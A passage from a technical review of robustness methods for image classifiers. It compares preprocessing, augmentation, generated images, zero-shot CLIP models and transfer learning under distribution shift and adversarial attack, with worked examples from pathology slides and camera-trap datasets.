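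It is less certain how unfamiliar the distortions are. LAION-C's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from LAION is about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C, but a strong distortion might score high on this measure even if the web contained examples of it. Li and colleagues also cite the models' lower accuracy on LAION-C as evidence that it is unfamiliar, but it would be circular to then use the same scores to judge how models handle unfamiliar images. Photo mosaics and glitch art exist online, so some of these distortions are probably rare in the training data rather than absent.

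### Holding out one style at web scale

The presence of similar images in the training data explains much of CLIP's success on sketches and paintings, since most of its advantage there disappears when the training data contain no renditions. But CLIP can also apply what it learned from one style to another, and large web-trained models handle strange distortions about as well as people do, so CLIP does more than recognise pictures it has already seen. Coverage of drawings also doesn't explain the results on new photographs, where deleting the renditions made no difference. A better explanation for those results seems to be the advantage that ImageNet models have on their own test set.

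Nobody knows whether generalisation to a missing style improves with scale. Kempf and colleagues removed one style at a time, but from small datasets. The style-removal experiment used up to 57 million images, but removed all renditions together. Researchers could answer the question by combining the two designs. They could extend the LAION classifiers to separate sketches, paintings, clip art and other styles, then train three CLIP models for each style. For sketches, they would remove every sketch from one training set, only the sketches of the tested classes from another, and an equal number of random images from a third. They would have to search samples of the first set by hand for leftover sketches, because even 0.1% of a billion images is a million.

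The researchers would repeat this with 50 million, 200 million and a billion images. If the model trained without sketches catches up with the one trained on the random deletions as the datasets grow, web-scale training teaches models to handle unseen styles. If it stays behind by the same proportion, as the models trained only on photographs did, a larger collection helps mainly because it covers more styles. When the training data is private, only the company that built the model can run this test or count the sketches in the data.

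## Which methods hold up against deliberate attack?

Fog and sensor noise don't depend on the classifier, but an attacker can study it and its defences, then choose the most damaging change permitted. For example, suppose a linear classifier computes a score w·x from pixel values x, a positive score is correct, and each value may change by up to b. Random changes of size b mostly cancel out and typically move the score by b√(Σwⱼ²). An attacker who chooses every change to lower the score can reduce it by bΣ|wⱼ|.

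In a linear model whose weights all have the same size, a deliberate change to the image is √d times as effective as a random one, where d is the number of values in the image. That is about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and almost 400 times for a 224-pixel ImageNet crop. Deep networks aren't linear, but around any one image they are often close enough to linear that invisible changes can fool them.

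Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call an attack adaptive if it is designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. They also point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, while its designers have to show that no permitted attack works. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on the defence's true robustness, and for several defences later attacks lowered it substantially.

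### Cleaning the image first

Adversarial changes are small and finely tuned, so preprocessing might remove them. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tests five preprocessing methods on ImageNet. The first three are cropping and rescaling, reducing each colour channel to 3 bits, and JPEG compression. The fourth, total variation minimisation, drops a random half of the pixels and looks for the smoothest picture that fits the rest. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches taken from a store of one million clean patches, so the result contains none of the attacker's pixels.

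Guo and colleagues trained networks on the transformed images. When the attacks targeted an ordinary ResNet-50, the best combination of defences and network was about 71% accurate. When the attacker had access to the retrained network but didn't know about the transformation, accuracy with cropping, total variation minimisation or quilting was between 31% and 50%. They expected the last two methods to be hard to attack even with full knowledge of the defence, because both involve random choices and neither has a usable gradient, which an attacker needs to work out in which direction to change each pixel.

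Athalye and colleagues got around both obstacles by approximating the missing gradients and averaging over the random choices. This cut the accuracy of the strongest transformation defence from over 60% to 0%, even with the smallest changes that Guo and colleagues had considered. Seven of the nine defences they examined, all from one 2018 conference, relied on missing, random or unusable gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

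The results of Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping the transformation secret helps, and Athalye and colleagues accept that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works. But then the protection lasts only as long as the secret, and a team can't tell from accuracy scores how long that will be.

Some results should make a reader suspicious of a claimed defence. If an attack can change an image without limit, any classifier's accuracy should fall to 0%, so if accuracy levels off above that, the attack is failing for some technical reason. The same is probably true if random guessing finds adversarial images that a gradient-based attack missed, or if a simple attack beats a more thorough one.

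### Purification with diffusion models

In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) returned to the idea with a much better image generator. Their method, DiffPure, adds a limited amount of noise to the incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. They prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise increases. But too much noise destroys the object, so the method needs an intermediate amount.

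The proof doesn't show that a moderate amount of noise is enough. On CIFAR-10, researchers usually let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels (8/255). After 100 of the 1,000 noise steps in a standard schedule, the noise is about five times as strong as that. This hides the change to any single pixel, but a pattern that the attacker coordinates across thousands of values is much harder to hide.

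DiffPure initially seemed to beat adversarial training, the leading defence, by up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on ImageNet. On kinds of attack that the adversarially trained networks had not seen in training, the lead was up to 36 points. Nie and colleagues had tried to test it fairly, but tracing gradients through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, so they reconstructed the gradients with a numerical solver.

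Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the solver was too inaccurate. They approximated the purifier with a shorter chain of denoising steps and computed gradients directly through that chain. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, before and after the stronger tests. PixelDefend, which Athalye and colleagues tested, uses an older generative model. DISCO purifies images without diffusion.

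| Defence | Earlier test | Stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 46 | 9 |
| DISCO | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| ADP | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| DiffPure | 74.4 | 46.8 |

Another test-time defence, SODEF, turned out to be harmful: its accuracy fell from 57.8% to 49.3%, below the 53.7% that the underlying classifier scored without it. Lee and Kim also found that DiffPure scored 63.6% against AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. AutoAttack works well on fixed networks, but DiffPure draws new noise each time it processes an image.

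Even the new figure may have been too high, because Lee and Kim's approximation still missed part of the gradient, according to *ADBM* (2024). In that paper's tests, DiffPure's accuracy under attack rose from 42.2% with 100 noise steps to 49.0% with 150, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.4% to 87.9%. Adding more noise can therefore make a purifier somewhat more robust, but it lowers clean accuracy.

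Purification remains an active field, with better testing than in 2022. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, tests it with complete gradients because several studies had found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of such defences. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they seldom restored the original image, and mostly smoothed the attacker's changes into something more uniform. Early results may also have looked better because diffusion models need so much compute that researchers ran fewer attack steps. *Keep It Real* (2025) argues that a defence is not robust just because attacking it takes a lot of compute.

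### Training on the worst copy

Adversarial training is augmentation in which an attack chooses the altered copy. It replaces the average over random transformations with a maximum:

min over θ of (1/n) Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ b of L(h(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the weights of the network h, and δ is the change to image xᵢ. Each training step first searches for a change that raises the loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. A typical search takes ten gradient steps, so one update costs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

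In the linear classifier, if a pixel averages +m in one class and −m in the other, giving it a weight w adds wm to the average score but lets the attacker subtract wb, so the weight helps only if m is larger than b. Training the network this way therefore discards the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, and clean accuracy usually drops because those patterns helped to predict the label.

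Athalye and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and could not reduce its accuracy below the level its designers had reported. It scored 47% against pixel changes of up to 8/255, and adding PixelDefend made it no more robust. Another defence, which recodes each pixel value as a series of zeros and ones, had reached 80% when combined with adversarial training. Its accuracy fell to 30% under a better attack, because the training had used a weak attack and the network had learned to resist only that one.

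This is also the main argument against the method, because networks resist the kind and size of change they trained on much more reliably than any other. Purification's separate cleaning step avoids this limitation by design, but so far it has given less protection against the changes that both methods are meant to stop.

### Why robustness takes more images

In 2018 Schmidt and colleagues argued that a robust classifier can need far more training data than an accurate one. A simplified version of their example has two classes and images of 10,000 pixels. Each pixel averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random variation of spread 10. The classifier's weights w are the average of n training images, with the signs reversed for the second class. If θ is now the true class centre, a vector of ones, accuracy under attack is

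Φ( (w·θ − bΣ|wⱼ|) / (10‖w‖) ).

With n = 10 training images, ordinary accuracy (b = 0) is 99.9%, but it falls to about 73% if the attacker can change each pixel by 0.3. With n = 100, accuracy is close to 100% even under attack. Training on only ten images leaves a large random error in every weight. These errors mostly cancel on ordinary images, but the attacker can exploit each of them because Σ|wⱼ| adds them up regardless of sign. In the original analysis, the extra data required grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels.

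The additional images don't need human labels. In 2019 Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 unlabelled web images, used an ordinary classifier to predict their labels, and added them to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. This raised accuracy under attack more than five percentage points above the best earlier results. In 2021 Gowal and colleagues replaced the web images with images from generators trained only on CIFAR-10, which brought accuracy under attack to 66%. Diffusion models worked best, and in 2023 Wang, Pang and colleagues used them to generate up to 50 million images.

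Such a generator can help a network use the information in the original images, even though it adds no new information about the classes. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often starts to fall while the training loss is still improving, because the network is memorising how to resist attacks on particular images. A network trained on millions of different images has little opportunity to memorise in this way.

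Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the diffusion model's internal features as well as its pictures. If f(x + δ) is the classifier's feature vector for an attacked image, and z the frozen diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy version of the clean image, they add the term

−λ cos(g(f(x + δ)), z)

to the training loss, where g is a small network that translates between the two kinds of features. The classifier thus learns to see in the attacked image what the diffusion model sees in the clean one. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent on clean images and under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255.

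| Generated images | Network | Adversarial training | With diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 84.6 / 55.3 | 89.2 / 57.7 |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 91.1 / 63.4 | 92.3 / 64.1 |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 92.4 / 67.3 | 93.2 / 67.9 |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 94.4 / 71.3 | 95.1 / 72.0 |

The rows also differ in network and length of training, so the improvement down the table can't be attributed to the images alone. Still, the combined recipe has almost eliminated the loss of clean accuracy on this dataset, where the ordinary wide ResNet that Athalye and colleagues trained scored 95%. The diffusion features add 2.4 points under attack without generated images but less than one point with a million or more, so they seem to be useful partly as a substitute for data.

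On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255 and four million generated images, the diffusion model's features raised one network's accuracy under attack from 54.3% to 56.4% and its clean accuracy from 74.4% to 76.3%. Huang and colleagues also tested whether any encoder trained on noisy images would work. When they replaced the diffusion model with a classifier trained on noisy images, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 with one million images was 62.6%, slightly worse than with no such features.

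### A ceiling near 90%

More computation will probably not close the remaining gap. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues measured how accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 depends on network size and on the amount and quality of generated data. Their best network reached 74%, compared with 72.0% for Huang and colleagues' smaller network. Their fitted curves level off at about 90%, and further progress towards that limit through scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

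They then showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the altered images no longer show their original class, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide and changing every pixel by 8/255 can turn an unclear frog into an unclear bird. A network that still answered "frog" would score higher without recognizing the image more accurately. Part of the gap between 74% and 100% therefore comes from test images whose labels no longer match what they show.

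The RobustBench ranking relies on AutoAttack and excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation for each test image. According to Huang and colleagues, every competitive model in the ranking uses adversarial training. The exclusion partly explains this result, so the ranking is not independent evidence against purification. The rule is still reasonable, because such defences have often failed against attacks designed for them.

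### Pretraining gives a better start, not a defence

Pretraining can supply some of the data that adversarial training needs. In 2019 Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika adversarially pretrained a network on a reduced-size ImageNet, then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack rose from about 46% to 57%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Both stages used attacked images, so the result doesn't show that ordinary pretraining protects a network.

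Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, hoped to avoid adversarial training. They trained a small classifier on the features of a frozen diffusion model, which had been trained to remove noise from images. One version reached 73% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 56% under AutoAttack, which would be remarkable for a method that takes so little compute.

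Their other results cast doubt on that number. A plain 20-step attack reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 39%, and one component of AutoAttack alone reduced it to 44%. The full set should reduce accuracy at least as much as any of its parts, so this mismatch is one of the warning signs above. The method adds random noise to each image before extracting features, and Huang and colleagues report that accuracy drops substantially when the attack accounts for that randomness. With the noise fixed, they found that diffusion features resist very small changes better than ordinary features but still need adversarial training to be competitive. Yagoda and colleagues rank their method below adversarially trained networks and recommend it because it takes little compute.

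### CLIP under attack

The variety of CLIP's training images gives it almost no protection against an attacker, because practically no web images contain changes calculated to mislead it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, tested a small CLIP model on 16 datasets with pixel changes of at most 1/255, a single brightness step. Average accuracy fell from 60.0% to 17.4% under a ten-step attack and to 1.7% under AutoAttack.

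Adversarial fine-tuning is the usual remedy. The difficulty is to make CLIP robust on one dataset without losing its ability to classify everything else. Three methods handle this differently:

- TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the image encoder to match attacked images with the prompt for the correct class. It is ordinary adversarial training with CLIP's text vectors as the classifier.
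- PMG-AFT, from Wang and colleagues, adds two terms to TeCoA's loss. One keeps the predictions for attacked images close to those of the original CLIP, and the other keeps them close to the new model's predictions for clean images.
- FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no labels. It minimises the largest value of ‖f₀(x) − f(x + δ)‖² that an attacker can produce, where f₀ is the original encoder and f the new one.

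All three reduce clean accuracy, but the size of the loss varies between tests. The table compares two sets of results on ImageNet, the second from *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Both teams used CLIP models of the same size, fine-tuned on TinyImageNet, and tested them with a ten-step attack that made changes of up to 1/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in per cent.

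| | Wang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.0 / 6.1 | 62.1 / 1.1 |
| TeCoA | 43.7 / 16.5 | 36.0 / 19.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 56.8 / 17.3 | 37.3 / 22.1 |
| FARE | – | 50.4 / 14.0 |

PMG-AFT loses only five points of clean accuracy in its designers' own test, but 25 in the later one, slightly less than TeCoA. The training settings may explain the difference, but a team can't count on the smaller loss. In the later test, FARE keeps the most clean accuracy and gains the least robustness, which makes sense because it tries to keep the features unchanged.

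These models are also robust only to tiny changes. When Zhu and colleagues allowed changes of 4/255, accuracy on pet breeds fell to 5.1% for PMG-AFT, 3.7% for TeCoA and 0.3% for FARE. RobustBench's ImageNet ranking tests networks against changes of that size, but those networks were trained on ImageNet's labels and can recognize only its classes.

Larger encoders may lose less clean accuracy. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) report 74.7% clean accuracy on ImageNet for a large CLIP model fine-tuned with FARE to resist pixel changes of up to 2/255, compared with 75.5% for the unmodified model. FARE's designers had fine-tuned that model on ImageNet's own images, without labels, so the small loss may not carry over to other tasks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied FARE to still larger encoders and extended it to CLIP's text encoder, where changing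 a single character can cause errors. Robustness to such changes matters more for search and image generation than for classification, where the user writes the prompts.

Zhu and colleagues propose COLA, a defence that requires no training. It takes five views of each image, such as crops and mirror images, projects their features onto the main directions of CLIP's text vectors, and matches the views with 50 descriptions of each class. Accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rose from 1.1% to 50.0%, far above any adversarially fine-tuned model in the table, and clean accuracy rose slightly, to 62.8%.

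The projection can't explain much of this gain. If a text vector t lies in the subspace and P is the projection, then t·(Pu) = t·u for any image vector u, so the projection doesn't change the ranking of the classes for a single view. CLIP's text vectors lie mostly in that subspace, and in Zhu and colleagues' own comparison the projection adds only about three points on ImageNet and its variants. Most of the improvement must come from the additional views and descriptions. Guo and colleagues' random crops worked in a similar way, until Athalye and colleagues designed an attack that averaged over the crops. Zhu and colleagues gave the attacker full access to CLIP's weights but left attacks designed against COLA itself to future work, so the 50% is the same kind of figure as those in the "earlier test" column for the purifiers.

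## How the methods compare on the same tests, by cost and in combination

Ordinary training on the tumour images of Camelyon17 gave 65.2% accuracy at the unfamiliar test hospital in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023), but 78.3% in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025). Differences in the networks and training settings presumably explain the 13-point gap, which is larger than the gain from many robustness methods. To rank methods fairly, researchers have to compare them within one study and keep everything else fixed.

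### Nineteen methods and three kinds of shift

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) compared 19 methods using more than 85,000 trained models. The methods included ImageNet pretraining, hand-designed augmentation and learned augmentation, in which a network called CycleGAN changes one attribute of an image, such as the hospital it appears to come from, and leaves the rest alone. The study used four datasets of simple objects, plus Camelyon17 and the camera-trap photographs of iWildCam. On each dataset, it used the same ResNet for every method unless architectures were being compared, searched over each method's settings and used five random seeds.

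Coloured shapes can illustrate the three shifts. Under spurious correlation, colour predicts shape in the training data but not in the test data. Under low-data drift, the training set has only a few red shapes, and under unseen data shift it has none.

Learned augmentation did best under spurious correlation, and pretraining did best under low-data drift. Under unseen data shift, pretraining and the standard ImageNet augmentations ranked highest overall, but not on the two real datasets, Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Pretraining didn't help on Camelyon17, where augmentation was among the best methods. On iWildCam, changing the architecture helped most. Colour changes were essential on two of the simple datasets but harmful on Camelyon17. With smaller training sets, hand-designed augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and learned augmentation still did well. Wiles and colleagues conclude that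 nobody can pick the best method from the dataset alone.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* seems to contradict even the finding that some methods help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ordinary training with eight algorithms designed for unseen domains, on seven datasets. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm per test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, while the eight algorithms ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%.

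But "ordinary training" here already included two data-centric methods. On every dataset except two sets of handwritten digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with random crops, mirror images and colour changes. The baseline that Wiles and colleagues used had neither pretraining nor augmentation. The two studies are therefore compatible, because pretraining and augmentation often bring large gains, and special training algorithms add little once both are in place. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments don't show how much each method contributed, because all their algorithms used both.

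The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of algorithm. Tuning ordinary training on a separate sample of labelled images from the test domain raised average accuracy from 67.0% to 68.9%, and accuracy on photographs from new camera traps from 47.2% to 52.7%. A few labelled images from the new site may help more than a more sophisticated training method.

### Normalising stains or varying them

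Pathologists usually stain tissue with hematoxylin, which colours cell nuclei blue, and eosin, which colours most of the rest pink. The shades differ between laboratories, so a team can normalise them or vary them during training.

Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) compared the two directly in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization*. They trained 760 small networks for four tasks on slides from one Dutch hospital, then tested them on nine outside datasets. They varied only the normalisation and augmentation, keeping the network and training procedure the same.

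Their stain augmentation relies on the fact that stains absorb light in proportion to their amounts. If I is the light that passes through the tissue and I₀ the light that enters it, then in each colour channel

−ln(I/I₀) = c_H v_H + c_E v_E,

where c_H and c_E are the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin at that pixel, and v_H and v_E are how strongly each absorbs that colour. The software solves for the two amounts, changes each slightly at random, and converts the result back to a picture. The cells keep their shapes, but the slide looks as if another laboratory had stained it.

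The next table shows the average results for lymph-node tumours across four outside hospitals. The score is the probability that the network rates a random tumour patch higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance. Training for every network included geometric changes, noise, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast.

| Normalisation | Without stain augmentation | With light stain augmentation |
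|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Lookup table based on cell nuclei | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Separating the stains | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Style transfer | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Learned network | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Normalisation turns a nearly useless classifier into a fairly good one when it is trained without stain augmentation. It adds nothing when stain augmentation is used, and the two older normalisation methods then lower the score. The learned normaliser is the best substitute for stain augmentation, but it still relies on augmentation, since Tellez and colleagues trained it to undo random colour changes.

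Light stain augmentation without normalisation ranked first across all nine outside datasets. It also adds no computation when the classifier is in use, whereas normalising one large slide took 22 to 218 minutes on the hardware of the time. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023), which used 1,260 training runs on images of dividing cells and left out each domain in turn, also found that simple stain augmentation considerably improved ordinary training.

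Tellez and colleagues found that general changes of hue and saturation worked about as well as stain-specific ones, but Wiles and colleagues found that colour changes hurt performance on Camelyon17. The results could differ because the colour changes were of different strengths. The difference could also be due to chance, because accuracy at Camelyon17's unfamiliar hospital varies widely even among networks that do equally well at the familiar ones.

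### Augmentation designed for one known shift

Gao and colleagues explain why stain augmentation works so well, and why randomising more isn't always better. Hospitals differ in spurious features, such as stain colour, but also in informative ones. For example, at one of Camelyon17's three training hospitals, nearly half of the patients had later-stage cancer, and the stage affects what the tumours look like. A targeted augmentation randomises only the spurious features.

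With only three hospitals, a network can learn to infer each hospital's typical stage from its stain. More slides from the same hospitals don't correct this, because the same pairs of stain and stage recur. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. If the number of training domains D is smaller than the number of features that describe a domain, the model can't identify which of those features matter, however many images it has. Targeted augmentation removes the spurious features, so the excess error on new domains falls roughly as (log D)/D once D is large enough relative to the number of informative features.

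Randomising all the features that differ between domains, including the informative ones, leaves an excess error of

τ⁴‖β‖² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance of those features between domains, σ² their variance within a domain, and β the weights that the informative features should have. D doesn't appear, so adding hospitals never reduces this error.

The experiments match the theory fairly well. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital was 65.2% without augmentation, 75.3% with RandAugment (the best of the general-purpose methods), and 90.5% with stain augmentation. On iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out the animals and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They measured macro F1, which balances missed animals against false alarms and gives every species equal weight. On new cameras, it was 30.2 without augmentation, 34.7 with backgrounds chosen from all the cameras, and 36.5 with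 backgrounds only from cameras that had recorded the same species. This restriction preserves information about habitat, since an elephant is more likely to appear on a savanna than in a Guatemalan forest.

This approach requires someone to know which features are spurious.

### More images or larger models

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 existing models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Most of their "attacks" are visible edits not tailored to the model: colour changes, ImageNet-C's corruptions, geometric patterns laid over the picture, and objects moved to artificial backgrounds. They also counted ImageNet-R's paintings and toys as an attack. The study is therefore about distribution shift and provides little evidence about the bounded attacks in the previous section.

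The failure rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the edit. Fitting it against one quantity at a time gives

failure rate (%) = 55.5 − 3.16 log₁₀(images),

failure rate (%) = 141.2 − 13.39 log₁₀(weights).

By these fits, ten times as many training images lower the failure rate by about 3 points, and ten times as many weights in the network lower it by 13. But laboratories tend to train larger models on more images, and the correlation between the two was 0.59. The joint fit allows for this:

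failure rate (%) = 137.7 − 0.46 log₁₀(images) − 12.53 log₁₀(weights).

The estimated effect of the data nearly vanishes in the joint fit, which also includes the number of weights. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the predicted failure rate by 13 points in the separate fit and by 2 in the joint one. The two fits agree if a model with ten times as many training images typically had about 1.6 times as many weights. Since log₁₀(1.6) is about 0.2, the joint fit's coefficients for images and weights then give 0.46 + 12.53 × 0.2, which is close to the separate fit's 3.16.

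The joint fit probably understates the value of data, because it treats all images and all architectures as equivalent. Two of the 36 models allow a cleaner comparison, though they are only one pair. Both are CLIP models with nearly identical networks, trained on data selected with MetaCLIP's method. The one trained on 400 million images had a failure rate of 27.1%, and the one trained on 2.5 billion had 24.3%. That is a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in images, close to the separate fit.

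The type of data also seems to matter. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. The best SigLIP models came close but were trained on about 155 times as many images. Zimmerli and colleagues credit the curation, which may well have helped, but DINOv2 also learns by a different method. It also had an advantage on tests built from ImageNet photographs because its final layer was trained on ImageNet's labels, while the CLIP models worked zero-shot with a single prompt.

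Curation can also leave gaps in the training data. The CLIP model trained on DFN's filtered data handled colour changes much better than the smaller MetaCLIP model, but it failed on 87.7% of images overlaid with the most opaque circles, compared with 83.0% for MetaCLIP. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter discarded pictures of partly hidden objects.

The 36 models also differ in architecture, which complicates the comparison; they include several kinds of convolutional network and transformer. *CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) trained CLIP-type models of similar size on the same 12 million captioned images. Changing how the image transformer represents each patch's position raised average accuracy on five ImageNet variants from 27.2% to 33.2%. Replacing both encoders with Mamba networks, which process a sequence without a transformer's attention mechanism, raised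 it to 35.2%. Differences of this size between models with different architectures therefore needn't come from the data.

When the shift is known, a little augmentation can make up for a large difference in scale. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for three passes through ImageNet, with a geometric pattern over half of the images. They tested it on ten classes under a different, denser pattern at twice the opacity. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on this test from 26.2% to 87.2%, about the same as a mid-sized DINOv2 model (86.5%). The improvement carried over to patterns with new shapes and sizes, but mostly not to new colours.

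### Gains that overlap

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a large CLIP model on Camelyon17, and their results show how much the mistakes corrected by pretraining and by stain augmentation overlap. The table lists errors per 1,000 patches from the new hospital, calculated from their accuracies.

| | Without stain augmentation | With stain augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 348 | 95 |
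| Large CLIP model, fine-tuned | 40 | 29 |

Stain augmentation removed 73% of the standard network's errors but only 28% of CLIP's. If it had removed 73% from both, CLIP would have been left with about 11 errors, so the gains from augmentation and pretraining overlap considerably. The CLIP network is also much larger, which may account for some of the improvement in the second row. On iWildCam, targeted augmentation added 6.3 points to the standard network's score and 2.0 to CLIP's.

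Augmentation can also replace some pretraining data. In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) trained vision transformers on the public ImageNet-21k dataset with more augmentation and regularisation. Training took more compute, but the models matched or beat similar ones trained on Google's private collection of 300 million images, which is more than ten times as large.

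Newer work finds that augmentation still helps in large-scale pretraining, but less. *TuringViT* (2026) added improvements one at a time to the training of an image–text model, keeping the network and the number of passes fixed. Augmentation raised average zero-shot accuracy from 73.5% to 74.4%. It was added after rewritten captions and varied image resolution, and might have helped more if it had come first. Adding video later raised accuracy by 1.9 points on ObjectNet and 2.6 on ImageNet-A, perhaps because video shows objects from changing viewpoints, which is hard to imitate by editing a photograph.

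The benefits of different augmentations also overlap. *ForAug* (2025) used ten networks and five existing augmentation recipes to test a method that recombines objects and backgrounds. The method helped consistently when the existing recipe was weak or moderate. With strong recipes, the gain on ImageNet shrank for small networks, but larger networks still benefited. Some networks that gained nothing on ImageNet did better after fine-tuning on other tasks, so testing only on ImageNet can make a useful augmentation look redundant.

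Pretraining and augmentation are still a good default combination. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) tested each of seven pretrained models with five training methods on five datasets. Ordinary training with augmentation was a very strong baseline when the pretrained model suited the task.

### What each approach needs and costs

The table summarises the five approaches and compares the resources each needs with those needed to train and run an ordinary classifier. The last two columns draw on experiments from this section and earlier ones.

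| Approach | What the team must know | Training cost | Cost per image in use | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | The change, and how to reverse or standardise it | None for fixed operations, small for learned ones | From almost nothing (resizing) to many minutes per slide (stain normalisation) | Decoders, resizing, object size, stain colour | New styles and viewpoints, deliberate attack |
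| Augmentation | Which changes keep the label, and ideally which shift to expect | Often 1 to 1.3 times the usual, about 11 times for adversarial training | None | Corruptions similar to the simulated ones, stain colour, bounded attacks (with adversarial training) | New viewpoints, unfamiliar corruptions |
| Generated images | Which conditions are missing, and a generator that can draw them | Making the images, plus longer training | None | Simulated weather, extra data for adversarial training | Natural shifts, fine distinctions such as aircraft models |
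| Zero-shot models | Class names and suitable prompts | None for the user, very high for the maker | One pass through an often large encoder | Sketches, paintings, unusual viewpoints | Tissue, satellite images, heavy corruption, deliberate attack |
| Transfer learning | Labels for the task, and a suitable pretrained encoder | Low for a linear probe, moderate for full fine-tuning | One pass through the encoder | New cameras, hospitals and regions | Biased target data, deliberate attack |

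A zero-shot model costs its user nothing to train because another organisation has already paid for the training, but its large encoder may make it more expensive overall than a small network trained with augmentation once each has processed a few hundred million images. Fine-tuning takes little compute, but careless fine-tuning can remove much of the robustness gained in pretraining.

### A tissue-slide classifier at a new hospital

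Suppose a team has labelled slides from three hospitals and wants to find tumours in slides from a fourth. Zero-shot classification is a poor choice because CLIP was weak at detecting lymph-node tumours and the team already has labels to train on.

The step that takes the least work is matching the images' scale. A cell 10 micrometres wide covers 40 pixels in a slide scanned at 0.25 micrometres per pixel, but only 20 at 0.5. The file normally contains the resolution, so the team can resize every slide to the same scale. It should also use the same decoder and resizer everywhere.

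Next, the team needs an encoder. It could fine-tune a large CLIP model, as Gao and colleagues did, or use a pathology foundation model, an encoder pretrained on a large collection of tissue slides. But specialised pretraining doesn't guarantee robustness. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models and found that their robustness varied widely. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the hospital with 93–99% accuracy from the features of all but one model. Biological differences outweighed the differences between hospitals in only one model.

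*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes Kömen and colleagues' later comparison of 20 models. Models with more training data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.69), but none was fully robust. Normalising the stains and then correcting the features for hospital differences still didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy between hospitals. The team therefore has reason to test its choice of encoder.

If the team can process the same tissue with different stains or scanners, it can fine-tune the encoder on the matching images. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that this helped several pathology models.

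The team then fine-tunes the encoder with light stain augmentation, which needs few resources and has the best evidence. To choose the settings, it should train on two hospitals, test on the third, and repeat this for each hospital. Accuracy at familiar hospitals would be misleading, because it can favor a model that does worse at new ones. In the CLIP experiment of Gao and colleagues, stain augmentation lowered accuracy at the familiar hospitals from 99.5% to 99.4% but raised it at the new hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%.

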